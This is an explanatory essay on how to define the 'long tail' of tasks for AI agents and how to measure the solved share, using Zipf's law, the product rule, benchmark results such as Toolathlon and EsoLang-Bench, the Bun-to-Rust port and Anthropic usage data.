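# The long tail of tasks for AI agents: how to define it and measure what has been solved

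## What the long tail of tasks is

The long tail of tasks is the large set of jobs that each come up rarely but together may make up a big part of the work people need done. The name refers to the shape of a bar chart that shows how often each kind of task comes up, ordered from most to least frequent. The bars drop quickly from a few tall ones, the head, to a very long row of short ones, the tail. Writers on artificial intelligence use the term for the unusual work that AI systems do not yet handle reliably.

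One claim about AI progress is that most of the benefits so far have come from moving ever rarer kinds of task out of the tail by approximately solving them. On this account, progress is gradual, and the benefits add up as systems learn to do first what nearly everyone asks for, then what some people ask for occasionally.

The claim is a reply to Noosphere89, a commenter on the online forum LessWrong, who argues that most of AI's value comes from the long tail, and that keeping a human on watch removes nearly all the value of automating a job. If that is right, AI systems can improve steadily while their value rises in jumps, because a small gain in reliability is worth far more once an AI can take over a task completely instead of helping a person with it. Both sides think the tail matters, but they disagree about whether the benefits have been arriving as the tail shrinks or will mostly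 arrive at the end. No evidence can settle this until "the long tail" is defined as something that can be counted.

### The basic terms

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. An agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task in steps. For example, when a user asks it to fix a bug, it opens the file, edits it, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools and runs this loop. It passes the model's commands to the computer, returns the output, and stops the run under set conditions, such as when the tests pass or after fifty steps. The same model can succeed in one scaffold and fail in another, so a test result applies to the model and scaffold together.

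A task class is a group of tasks similar enough to count as one kind. One example is applying a patch to a file. A patch lists lines to remove and lines to replace them with, and the job is much the same each time even though the files differ. An agent's success rate on a task class is the share of attempts that reach the goal. If an agent applies 200 patches and 190 of the files come out right, its success rate is 95%.

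A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare systems. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* reports that many of the longer tasks in a well-known benchmark from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, are cryptography or machine learning challenges. A benchmark score covers only the tasks its makers chose to include and doesn't show how often people need those tasks done in ordinary work. An agent that passes 80 tasks out of 100 might therefore be able to handle most of an office's weekly requests or hardly any of them. To estimate that share, one needs to know how often each kind of task comes up in the office.

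### Zipf's law

Many things that people count fall into a similar pattern, which bears the name of the American linguist George Kingsley Zipf. Rank the items from most to least frequent, and the frequency of each is roughly in inverse proportion to its rank. For N task classes, the class at rank k would make up this share of all tasks:

share(k) = (1/k^s) ÷ (1/1^s + 1/2^s + … + 1/N^s)

The exponent s sets how steeply the frequencies fall. In the classic form, s equals 1, so the second item is half as frequent as the first and the third is one third as frequent. The sum on the right only makes the shares add up to 100%.

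Word frequencies are the standard example. In the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. Even for words, the law is only approximate. From the count for "the", it predicts about 35,000 for the second word, which is close, and about 23,300 for the third, which is well below the actual count.

Suppose all work falls into 10,000 task classes. The table gives the share of tasks in each band of ranks for two values of the exponent.

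| Rank of the task class | Number of classes | Share of all tasks, s = 1 | Share of all tasks, s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 10 | 30% | 77% |
| 11 to 100 | 90 | 23% | 16% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 900 | 23% | 5% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 9,000 | 24% | 2% |

When s is 1, the most common class accounts for about one task in ten, and the class at rank 5,000 accounts for about one in 49,000, too few to justify building a product for it alone. But the 9,990 classes outside the top ten together account for 70% of tasks. Each tenfold increase in rank adds roughly the same share of tasks. A developer whose agent handles the top 100 classes has to add the next 900 to gain 23 percentage points of coverage, and then the remaining 9,000 to gain another 24.

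When s is 1.5, the head outweighs the tail instead. The top ten classes cover more than three quarters of all tasks, and the last 9,000 cover very few. Whether the tail outweighs the head therefore depends on the shape of the particular distribution, which has to be measured. The fact that words roughly follow Zipf's law is not evidence that office work or programming does. The answer also depends on how finely the work is divided. Extending the s = 1 list to 100,000 classes lowers the top ten's share from 30% to 24%.

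The idea of working down such a ranking predates today's agents. Nautilus' *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* describes it as an engineering strategy of starting with the most common cases of some intelligent behaviour, working out how to handle them, and refining the system until it seems to handle, say, 99.9% of the cases that matter. How many classes an agent must handle depends on both the threshold and the exponent s. To cover 90% of tasks in the example above, an agent needs only the top 51 classes if s is 1.5, but about 3,760 if s is 1. To cover 99.9%, it needs about 7,800 classes if s is 1.5 and 9,900 if s is 1, so the exponent makes much less difference at that threshold.

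### The product rule

So far each task has been a single thing that an agent either can or cannot do. Real jobs usually have many steps, and small failure rates pile up. If a job has n steps, if each step succeeds with probability p independently of the others, and if one failed step ruins the job, then the whole job succeeds with probability

p^n

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a twenty-step job with probability 0.95^20, or 36%. At 99% per step, it completes the job 82% of the time. To complete it 95% of the time, the agent needs to get each step right about 99.7% of the time, or fail about one step in 390 instead of one in 20.

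There is some evidence that agents behave this way. *Is there a half life for the success rates of AI agents* fits a simple model to Kwa and colleagues' 2025 results on a suite of research-engineering tasks. The model assumes a constant rate of failure for every minute that a human would need for the task, which is the product rule with minutes in place of steps. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. The model fits the results well, which suggests that agents fail longer tasks more often because those tasks contain more subtasks, any one of which can cause the whole task to fail. However, other causes could produce a similar curve, and the result comes from one kind of work.

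The rule also assumes a constant failure rate, which may not hold. An agent that reads a failed test and fixes its own mistake loses some time but can still finish the task. Noosphere89 raises the possibility of a Weibull curve, a standard formula for failure over time, in which the risk of failure falls as the work goes on. Under such a curve, the longest task that an agent completes 99% of the time could be one-twentieth as long as the constant-rate model predicts, because more of the failures come early and short tasks are therefore riskier than that model implies. A test that mixes familiar tasks with strange ones can also produce a falling risk, even without error correction, because the agent fails the strange ones early and the long runs that survive are mostly familiar work.

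The same arithmetic explains how rare steps can make an agent fail at common jobs. Suppose an agent handles 95% of steps, counted by how often they occur, and the other 5% belong to rare classes that it cannot do at all. If the rare steps are scattered at random, 64% of twenty-step jobs will contain at least one. John Wentworth's account of a mortgage startup, which Noosphere89 quotes, fits this pattern, since no single complication was very common but most loans had at least one. In practice complications probably cluster, because a borrower with an ex-spouse on the title is more likely to have alimony as well, so more jobs will have no rare steps than this calculation suggests.

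### Rare tasks and long tasks

A task's length and its rarity are separate properties, though they are easy to confuse because a long task has more room for rare steps. Closing a company's monthly accounts takes days, but thousands of firms do it every month. Recovering one table from a file in a forgotten format might take ten minutes and come up once in a career.

Test results can also blur the difference. Two of the explanations in *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* are that long tasks may take more steps, which gives an agent more chances to slip, and that they may more often require know-how in a field the model has not mastered. The essay treats missing know-how as a relatively unlikely explanation for METR's tasks, since AI models seem to have plenty of expertise in those fields, but as a possibly large one for AI systems' failures on big tasks in general. If slips are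 the problem, lower failure rates on ordinary steps will help everywhere, but an agent that lacks know-how in particular subjects will still get stuck on them until it improves in those subjects.

Suppose a new version of an agent raises the success rate from 60% to 96% on 300 half-hour tasks that users seldom request, but the rate stays at 15% on a handful of two-day jobs that come up all the time. Someone who takes "the long tail" to mean rare tasks would conclude that it has shrunk a great deal, while someone who takes it to mean long tasks would conclude that it hasn't changed. More tests of the same kind wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it is about what the term means. Someone who uses the term for unfamiliar tasks, where the agent cannot tell what success would look like, might reach a third conclusion, but these results don't record which tasks were unfamiliar.

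To make the claim about shrinking tails testable, a definition must specify which property puts a task class in the tail, such as rarity, length or unfamiliarity. It must also list the task classes and give each a weight, because the same agent can cover most of the work on one list and only a small part on another. Finally, it must set a threshold for "approximately solved". A 95% success rate may be enough for a first draft that an editor will read anyway, but an agent that has to complete twenty steps in a row at that rate without supervision will fail at nearly two jobs in three.

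## Deciding what makes a task belong to the tail

A definition of "the tail" needs a property that someone can check without measuring how well agents perform. The term usually means unusual work that agents can't yet do reliably, but under that usage a task leaves the tail whenever an agent masters it, so the tail shrinks by definition as agents improve.

At least five properties could place a task in the tail. The task can be rare in use, rare in training data, long, unfamiliar in a way that makes success hard to recognise, or dependent on knowledge that only one workplace has. Each property fits the everyday meaning of the tail for many tasks, but each also includes some tasks that agents do well or excludes some that they often fail.

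### Rare in use

A task class is rare in use if people seldom need it done. Rarity can be measured by the class's share of requests, working hours or pay, and the three shares can differ. An annual stocktake that takes one employee three weeks is a single request, but it fills about 6% of that person's working year.

The bar chart shows how often each task comes up. This frequency depends on what people need, so it doesn't change just because a new model comes out. It also directly affects how much people benefit from AI, because an agent saves them time only on tasks they need done.

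Agents also fail at common work. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in 32 real applications. In one task, the agent collects students' Python homework from email, runs each program and enters a grade in the course software. Teachers often do this kind of work, yet in October 2025 the best model on the campus tasks, Claude-4.5-Sonnet, succeeded in only 42.6% of its attempts. Newer models probably do better, but a definition based on use would have put these tasks in the head even though agents failed most of their attempts.

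### Rare in training data

A task class is rare in training data if the material a model learned from contains few or no examples of it. The developers of leading models don't publish that material, so researchers count examples in public substitutes such as C4, a large collection of web text, and GitHub, a site where programmers store code.

The evidence for this property comes from experiments that keep a procedure the same and change only how familiar it is. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, and decoding means counting back by the same number. Someone who can count back three places can also count back two. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on 100 news sentences at each of the 25 possible shifts, giving it the shift and an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the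 sentences with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. Shifts of one, three and thirteen are the most common in C4, and GPT-4 scored at least 50% on those three and below 3% on all the others.

The same thing happened with Pig Latin, a children's code that moves the first consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay". GPT-4 got 39% of sentences right in Pig Latin and 13% in a version the researchers invented, which adds "uv" instead.

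GPT-4's accuracy only roughly matches how common each cipher shift is. Thirteen is by far the most common shift in C4, but GPT-4 did better with one and three. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may differ from C4, and the same doubt applies to any frequency count that uses a public corpus in place of a model's training data.

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of these tests on a preview of o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason step by step before it answers. Most of the gap between common and rare tasks had disappeared. When o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words, it was right every time, and with the second letters, a much rarer request, it was right 99.9% of the time. The gap came back when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began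 with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also used far more tokens, the chunks of text in which a model reads and writes, on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than on the common ones, even though its accuracy was nearly the same. On the other three tasks, it used about as many tokens for the rare version as for the common one.

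*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on 80 short programming problems, from adding two numbers to some classic algorithms, in five obscure languages. These included Brainfuck and Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like plays. GitHub had 684,596 repositories tagged with Python, 2,028 with Brainfuck and 11 with Shakespeare. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in the obscure languages, even with the documentation in the prompt and up to five rounds of corrections based on error messages. Giving models three solved examples raised their scores by less than one percentage point on average.

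However, the languages in this experiment are awkward by design as well as unfamiliar. Brainfuck, for example, has no named variables and only eight commands, most of which move along a row of memory cells or change the numbers in them. A person who had used it for years would still write a sorting program faster in Python. The drop from 100% to 11% therefore reflects both rarity and difficulty, and the study can't show how much each contributes.

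A sequel, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), gave the same problems, in four of the five languages, to agents that could edit files and run their code any number of times. GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting solved 99.7% on average, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9% and Kimi K2.5 solved only 11.3%. Scores were much closer on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of ordinary programming, where all six agents in the study scored between 73% and 80%.

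The strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck instead of writing it directly. They ran the generated code and corrected the Python when that code failed. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed. The table shows how much the working conditions mattered for one model at one setting.

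| What GPT-5.4 could do | Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Read the documentation and answer once | 2 |
| Correct its answer up to five times after seeing errors | 5 |
| Work as an agent, but write all the Brainfuck itself | 29 |
| Work as an agent and generate Brainfuck from another language | 79 |

The first two rows come from the earlier study and the last two from the sequel, which also allowed three submissions per problem, so the results are not strictly comparable. Even so, a rise from 5 to 79 is hard to explain without the tools. GPT-5.4 turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. Knowing the strategy was not enough for weaker agents. When Sharma and colleagues described it to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in words, the model still solved only 12 Brainfuck problems, but when they gave it a library of Python helper code, it solved 64.

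The number of repositories doesn't predict which of these languages is hardest either. Brainfuck has the most repositories of the four, yet five of the six agents had their lowest or joint-lowest score in it. Whitespace has only 125 repositories, and three agents solved every problem in it.

Rarity in training data is therefore a good predictor of where a model will make mistakes when it has to answer without tools, as theories in which models learn frequent skills first would suggest. It is a worse predictor of what a strong agent can do when it can run its work and see what went wrong. For example, GPT-5.4 can write a sorting program in Brainfuck, which is among the rarest programming tasks.

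### Long

Length seems the easiest property to measure, but it can mean the time a skilled person would need (which time horizons use), the number of steps an agent takes, or the amount of text the agent reads and writes. The argument for using length is the product rule.

Bun is a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the language Zig. In May 2026 he had agents translate all of it into Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. The original had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments. According to Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, the translation took 11 days, while a small team of engineers would have needed a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and he used an early version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model, so he is not a neutral source. However, Willison (2026),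 a programmer who blogs about AI tools, notes that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since a release on June 17.

If length puts a task in the tail, this one belongs at the far end, and agents finished it. How they did so matters for the definition. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data needs to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, they translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. In later stages, agents fixed the compilation errors, got the main commands working, and went through the tests until they passed.

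Bun already had a test suite with about a million assertions, or individual checks. The tests were written in TypeScript and didn't depend on the language of Bun itself, so the agents could use them on the new version. When a test failed, an agent could tell that something was wrong and often roughly where. The agents could also find the answer to nearly every question about what the new code should do in the old code. Few large projects start with both a test suite like this and existing code to work from. The tests didn't catch everything, and the reviewing agents found bugs in code that compiled without errors, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner reports no attempt without the tests, so we don't know how far the agents would have got without them, but they would at least have had to decide for themselves what counted as working.

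Sumner also supplied much of the direction. He watched the work for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when something went wrong. Two minutes into the full translation, for instance, agents began interfering with one another's work through the version-control system, and he had the commands that caused this banned.

The port therefore shows that agents can finish a very long job when someone has split it into short pieces with a check on each, but not that a single agent can keep track of 11 days of work. A definition based on length would be better if it used the longest piece of work that one agent has to keep track of. It would still miss short tasks that agents fail, such as recovering a table from a file in a forgotten format.

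### Unfamiliar, with success hard to recognise

The forum reply to Noosphere89 that makes the claim about shrinking tails also includes a criterion for which tasks belong to the tail. In its author's experience, agents handle most common low-level tasks quite reliably if they get several attempts, even without human feedback. They struggle with tasks slightly beyond what they are good at, where they aren't sure what success looks like and the output isn't ordinary text. One example might be changing the design file for a metal bracket so that it fits a new motor. The file can open without errors and look reasonable even if the holes are two millimetres out of place.

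One way to measure this is to compare an agent's own verdict with an independent check. If an agent reports success on most of the runs that it has in fact failed, success on that task is hard for it to recognise. Another way is to compare single attempts with repeated ones. On Toolathlon, Claude-4.5-Sonnet succeeded in 38.6% of single attempts, but it succeeded at least once in three attempts on 51.9% of tasks. An agent that could always tell a good result from a bad one would have kept the good one and gained 13 percentage points. (It would also need some way to undo the bad attempts, which is harder once it has sent an email.)

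The criterion explains the Bun port and the Brainfuck results better than length or rarity does. Both jobs were extreme in other ways, but in both the agents could run something and see whether it worked. The criterion goes wrong when the output is ordinary text. An agent advising on the inheritance law of a very small country may be badly mistaken and have no way of noticing, yet the criterion leaves this task out of the tail because the answer is in prose.

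Defining the tail as the tasks unfamiliar to a model also makes progress hard to measure. A task that is unfamiliar to one model may be familiar to the next, so the tail would change with each release. Measuring change over time would require listing the tasks unfamiliar to one model and keeping that list fixed for later models.

### Known only in one workplace

Some tasks need facts that no public source contains, such as which customers get a discount, why a field in the database is always blank, or who must approve a refund. One test is to list the facts a job requires and mark the ones an outsider couldn't look up. A more practical test is how long a capable newcomer needs to prepare before taking over the job. If a short conversation and a look at the notes are enough, the job depends little on local knowledge, even if the work itself takes a long time.

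The argument for this property is that a model's general knowledge comes from training, while anything private has to fit into the text it is working with. A model can handle a few private facts, but it may struggle with hundreds that depend on one another. People have an advantage because they absorb such facts over weeks or months. This would explain why models do so well on self-contained contest problems and worse on a company's old and peculiar code. Sharma and colleagues justify testing obscure languages on related grounds, arguing that companies often have their own programming languages, configuration files and tools, which public data doesn't cover.

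But local knowledge doesn't always make a task hard. One Toolathlon task asks an agent to find overdue support tickets in a company's database, choose the right manual from a set of PDFs, and email managers and customers as the manual requires. If the manual is clear and complete, the agent can get most of the local knowledge by reading it. Filling out an expense form with a one-page policy is easier still, but it would also belong to the tail if the criterion were needing local knowledge.

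Results on the obscure languages also suggest that having the right documents may not be enough. GPT-5.4 had the Brainfuck documentation in every condition of the earlier study but solved almost nothing. It did far better once it could experiment freely. An agent doing office work can reread the manual, but it can't experiment in the same way, for example by sending customers five versions of an email to find out which one is right.

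### Lost direction and unseen errors

Which property matters most depends partly on how agents fail. One forum commenter, replying to Noosphere89, distinguishes two types of failure. In type A, the agent doesn't pursue a long-term goal strategically. In type B, something goes wrong in a subproblem and the agent can't tell what, so it goes in circles or otherwise fails to solve it. The commenter guesses that type B is far more common. If so, fixing type A alone would gain little, because a person has to be available for type B failures anyway and can also deal with the occasional type A failure. Other commenters think the main obstacle is staying on track through long and complicated work, which would make type A the bigger concern.

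Toolathlon offers some support for the guess. Li and colleagues sorted the tasks into three equal groups by the average number of turns agents took. Groups with more turns generally had lower success rates, but the middle group and the group with the most turns did not differ significantly, and Claude-4.5-Sonnet and GPT-5 both did better on the group with the most turns than on the middle one. Li and colleagues suggest that agents may have ended some runs before looking at all the available information. An agent that stops because it can't see that the work is unfinished fits type B.

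This evidence is weaker than it looks. Stopping early could also mean that the agent has lost track of the goal, which would be type A. The number of turns also comes from the agents' own runs, so a task they give up on quickly has few turns and may fall into a lower group even if doing it properly would take a long time.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a broader review of 27 papers on how agents fail, supports both sides. In one of the papers, web agents succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% when the same tasks came in a longer history, mainly because the agents lost track of their original objective and got stuck in loops. Losing the objective is a type A failure, but looping is part of the definition of type B. Other papers found that agents often can't tell which of several attempts has solved a task and have limited ability to notice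 and undo an early mistake, which are both type B failures. The review doesn't count how many failures belong to each type, and the papers' categories don't match the distinction between the two.

*Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) provides the best evidence that the amount of work matters in itself. It tested models on lists of small, simple jobs, such as adding a few numbers or sorting a few identifiers, and varied the length of the list. Across seven models that anyone can download, accuracy fell by 62.8% in relative terms as the combined input and output grew from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000. The best of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, got 90.9% of items right at the shortest length and 55.4% at the longest.

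This is worse than the product rule predicts, because the chance of failure on each item rose as the list grew. If that chance had stayed constant, longer lists would have contained more errors but the same share of correct items. Rarity can't explain the rise, because the items were of the same kinds at every length. Part of the rise comes from how lists without item numbers were scored, since one omission makes all the later answers count as wrong.

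When the models failed at sorting, they often produced a correctly sorted list of the wrong identifiers. Willette and colleagues conclude that the models understood the task but lost their place. This failure is hard to assign to either type because the models kept to the goal but lost track of where they were, and they had no feedback that would have revealed the error.

The researchers also told the models not to reason before answering and gave them no tools. An agent that can run code could sort all the identifiers with a short script, much as GPT-5.4 used Python to get around Brainfuck. The study therefore applies most directly to long work that an agent can't hand over to a program, such as reading 5,000 complaints and judging each one. The researchers advise people to number the items, save results along the way and split the work into small units. Sumner's agents did something similar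 when they translated Bun file by file.

Type B is plausibly more common than type A, but no study has counted the two, and "far more common" goes beyond the evidence. To test this, researchers could restart failed runs from the point where each went wrong, in two ways. In one set they would remind the agent of the overall goal, and in the other they would tell it what had gone wrong in the current step. If many more runs succeeded with the second kind of help, the guess that type B is more common would be right.

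### Five tasks under five properties

The table applies all five properties to some of the tasks discussed so far. The entries are judgements, since nobody has measured most of them.

| Task | Rare in use | Rare in training data | Long | Unfamiliar, success hard to recognise | Known only in one workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a patch to a file | No | No | No | No | No |
| Write a sorting program in Brainfuck, with tools to run it | Yes | Yes | No | No, the agent can test it | No |
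| Translate Bun from Zig to Rust | Yes | Partly: much Rust, but few ports of this kind | Yes | No, the tests existed already | No, the code is public |
| Handle overdue support tickets by the company's manual | No | Partly: the manual is private, but the steps are common | No | Partly: the agent can check the rules but not every judgement | Yes |
| Recover a table from a file in a forgotten format | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

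No two columns are the same. Counting by use puts three of these tasks in the tail, while counting by length puts only the Bun port there. If agents learned to recover tables from forgotten formats, the tail would shrink under only three of the five definitions.

Rarity in use is the best property for defining the tail when assessing the claim that AI's benefits have come from shrinking it. Those benefits depend on how much needed work agents take over, and rarity in use is the only one of the five properties that measures need. The other four better explain why an agent fails on a particular class of task. Rarity in training data helps a developer predict where a model without tools is likely to fail. Someone deciding how much work to give an agent before checking on it needs to know how long the task is and whether the agent can recognise its own mistakes, since that ability determines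 where a person has to look. A company that reads a good benchmark score should ask how much of its own work depends on things only its employees know, because public benchmarks mostly leave such work out.

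## Listing the tasks and weighting them

Once someone has listed the task classes and given each a weight, the solved share is a simple division:

solved share = weight of the solved classes ÷ weight of all the classes

The result depends on which tasks the list includes, how finely it divides them, and whether the weights count requests, hours or pay.

### Where a list can come from

O*NET is a US government database of what people do in their jobs, with more than 18,000 short task statements sorted by occupation. Nobody would give a language model many of these tasks, such as repairing a roof, so the list doesn't favour what agents do well. But it describes the usual duties of each job and covers few of the exceptions. For example, processing a mortgage application is the same duty whether or not the borrower has an ex-spouse on the title. O*NET also leaves out everything people do outside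 paid work. This matters for AI because, as *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports, 42% of conversations on the Claude.ai website were personal in February 2026.

Logs of AI use show what people ask for and how often. For its Anthropic Economic Index reports, Anthropic samples about a million conversations at a time and matches them to O*NET tasks. But logs contain only the tasks people bring to the AI. Someone who asks an agent to reconcile the company's accounts and gets three wrong answers will probably stop asking. The task then disappears from the logs, and the share of logged tasks that the agent solves goes up even though the agent hasn't improved. Other tasks never appear. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic suggests that people may not use Claude for a task if it needs data their company can't access or regulatory approval that hasn't been given.

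A survey shows how large such gaps might be. In the June 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to their sessions. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic thinks managers use Claude for other things, and many respondents named judgement and management as abilities AI lacks. If so, the logs are a poor measure of how much managing there is to do. The logs also cover only one company's customers, and outsiders can seldom check them. Anthropic let three outside research groups analyse about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and believed this was the first time an AI company had allowed public, independent studies of its usage data.

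Freelance job postings describe work people will pay for, so they provide prices as well as tasks. Anthropic uses them to estimate the value of work done with Claude Code. But companies rarely post a job that takes five minutes, requires access to customer records or makes sense only to someone who has worked there for a year. Postings also describe whole jobs, such as building a booking website, rather than the steps where an agent might fail.

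Benchmark suites, by contrast, include a way to check the result of each task. Their makers can only include tasks they can set up on a test machine and score, which rules out a lot of work that depends on private data or taste. Most also give every task the same weight, however many people need it done. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which draw on paid professional work, have more realistic tasks but don't weight them by demand either.

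Researchers could build a better list by asking a random sample of people to write down everything they do on randomly chosen days, including tasks they would never give to an AI. They could then use O*NET to look for occupations the sample had missed, logs to see which tasks people already give to agents, and benchmarks to estimate success rates. The survey would be expensive, and people would forget some small jobs, but the list would include tasks they have given up asking AI to do.

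### How finely to divide the work

Suppose the head includes every class with at least 1% of requests, and "fix a failing test" is in the head with 5%. If we split this class by testing framework, the software that runs the tests, into 50 classes of 0.1% each, all 50 are in the tail. The tail weight rises by five percentage points although the work is the same.

How finely tasks are divided also affects the solved share. An agent might fix 98% of failing tests in 47 of the frameworks but only 20% in the other three, for an average of 93%. If a class must reach 95% to count as solved, the single broad class adds nothing to the solved share, while the narrow classes add 4.7 percentage points. If the threshold is 90%, the broad class adds all 5 points, including 0.3 points of work in frameworks where the agent usually fails.

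In Anthropic's data for August 2025, the share of traffic in the ten largest categories depended heavily on how the company sorted the records. The data cover a million records from its API, the service businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The top ten categories held 44% of the traffic when Anthropic sorted the records into broad groups based on what customers asked for, but 28% when it sorted them by O*NET task.

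Software can change how finely work is divided into tasks without anyone intending it. Claude Code splits a programming job into many small calls to the model, and Anthropic labels each call as a separate task. As more coding moved to the API, it spread over many task classes, and the concentration of API traffic stayed roughly flat, but someone counting whole jobs might have seen concentration rise.

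Before testing any agent, researchers should write down when two tasks belong to the same class, so that they don't later choose broader or narrower classes to suit the results. One workable rule is that a person who can do one task could do the other after at most an hour's preparation. The rule refers to people because a rule based on agents' results would let researchers define classes around whatever agents fail at. Two people should then sort the same few hundred requests independently. If they often disagree, the definitions are too vague.

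The list should stay the same for every model compared, and new kinds of work should go into new classes labeled with the date they were added. It also helps to repeat the calculation with broader and narrower classes. If the solved share rises from 60% to 75% with one set of classes but stays at 60% with another, the evidence of progress is weak.

### Requests, hours or pay

Suppose a week's work consists of 90 ten-minute tasks, which an agent can do, and 10 tasks of two and a half hours each, which it can't. The solved share is 90% by count, but 37.5% by hours, because the short tasks take 15 of the 40 hours. If the short tasks pay $30 an hour and the long ones $60, the agent can do $450 worth of work out of $1,950, so the solved share by pay is 23%.

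Weighting tasks by number of requests is the right way to estimate how often a user will get what they ask for. Weighting by hours is better for estimating how much working time agents could free up. Weighting by pay comes closer to market value, but it gives unpaid work no weight.

Weights can differ a lot in real data too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study of 207,049 research-related Claude sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the sessions but, by Anthropic's estimate, 27.6% of researchers' time. The scientists Anthropic surveyed also ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to results than data analysis. An agent that could only analyse data would therefore look most useful if tasks were weighted by number of sessions.

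Hours should be the time a skilled person would need without AI, measured in a fixed base period. Otherwise a task that agents learn to do in two minutes will get almost no weight, and the solved share may fall because the agents succeeded. Statistical offices face a similar problem with price indices, and one of their solutions is to hold the basket of goods fixed.

The June 2026 edition of the Index suggests that tokens are a poor substitute for human hours, although AI companies can log tokens more easily. Anthropic found that work conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations typically used about twice as many tokens as those about tasks from the worst-paid third. But conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, even though pharmacists earn nearly three times as much.

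Some tasks also matter far more than their frequency or length suggests. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares severe car crashes to lottery jackpots, which are the reason people play but are too rare to appear in a typical sample of tickets. Restoring a company's records after a fire is a similarly rare but important office task. Reporting dangerous or critical tasks separately is clearer than inventing a weight to reflect their importance.

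*Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) measures how much of each occupation Claude can do by weighting tasks by their importance in the job and by Claude's success rate. A task with a 60% success rate counts for 60% of its importance weight, but it would add nothing to a solved share that requires a 95% success rate. If the success rate on every task in a job rose from 60% to 90%, Anthropic's measure would rise by half while the solved share stayed at zero.

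### How concentrated AI use is

The share of use that falls in the ten most common O*NET tasks roughly measures the size of the head. The table gives the figures from Anthropic's January and March 2026 reports.

| Date of sample | Top ten tasks, Claude.ai | Top ten tasks, API |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 21% | Not yet tracked |
| August 2025 | 23% | 28% |
| November 2025 | 24% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 19% | 33% |

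In November 2025, people used Claude.ai for more than 3,000 O*NET tasks. Correcting software errors accounted for 6% of conversations, but about three quarters of conversations involved tasks outside the ten most common.

The distribution follows Zipf's law quite closely among the most common tasks. For tasks with at least 0.1% of use in August 2025, the lines that Anthropic fitted to rank and share correspond to an exponent s of about 0.9, which makes the curve a little flatter than the classic s = 1. The rarest 80% of tasks accounted for only 12.7% of use on Claude.ai and 10.5% in the API, compared with about 27% if the same pattern had continued down a list of 3,000 tasks.

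Use therefore falls off faster among the rarest tasks than the pattern among common tasks would suggest. Anthropic offers two kinds of explanation. Some tasks are uncommon in general. For example, people debug software far more often than they negotiate circus contracts. Other tasks may be common in the economy, but a single obstacle keeps people from using Claude for them. Usage data can't distinguish between these cases, so they don't show that tasks rare in AI use are equally rare in the economy.

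Anthropic points to changes in who was using Claude.ai and why to explain the drop in concentration from 24% to 19%. Some coding had moved to the API, and newer users were asking about things like sports results. Coursework had also fallen from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because some students were on holiday. Almost all the tasks in the sample had appeared in earlier ones. The drop does not necessarily mean that people had begun to trust Claude with rarer tasks, since concentration can fall this much without any improvement in what agents can do.

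The newest edition, from June 2026, classifies conversations in Claude's chat and in Cowork, its agent for office work, by what Claude produced. Of just over 30 types of output, three cover 43% of conversations: explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%), and guidance (11%). The Decoder describes a coarser count of 1.2 million Cowork sessions from May 2026, in which business operations and text-based work made up about half. These figures help show what people do with Claude, but "documents and reports" is far too broad to be a task class, since it could include both a thank-you letter and an environmental impact assessment.

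### Estimating what nobody has listed

Any list made from a sample will miss some kinds of task. The Good–Turing estimator, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the share of future requests that will be of kinds missing from the sample. It uses only the number of requests whose kind appeared exactly once:

share of future requests of unseen kinds ≈ requests of a kind seen once ÷ all requests in the sample

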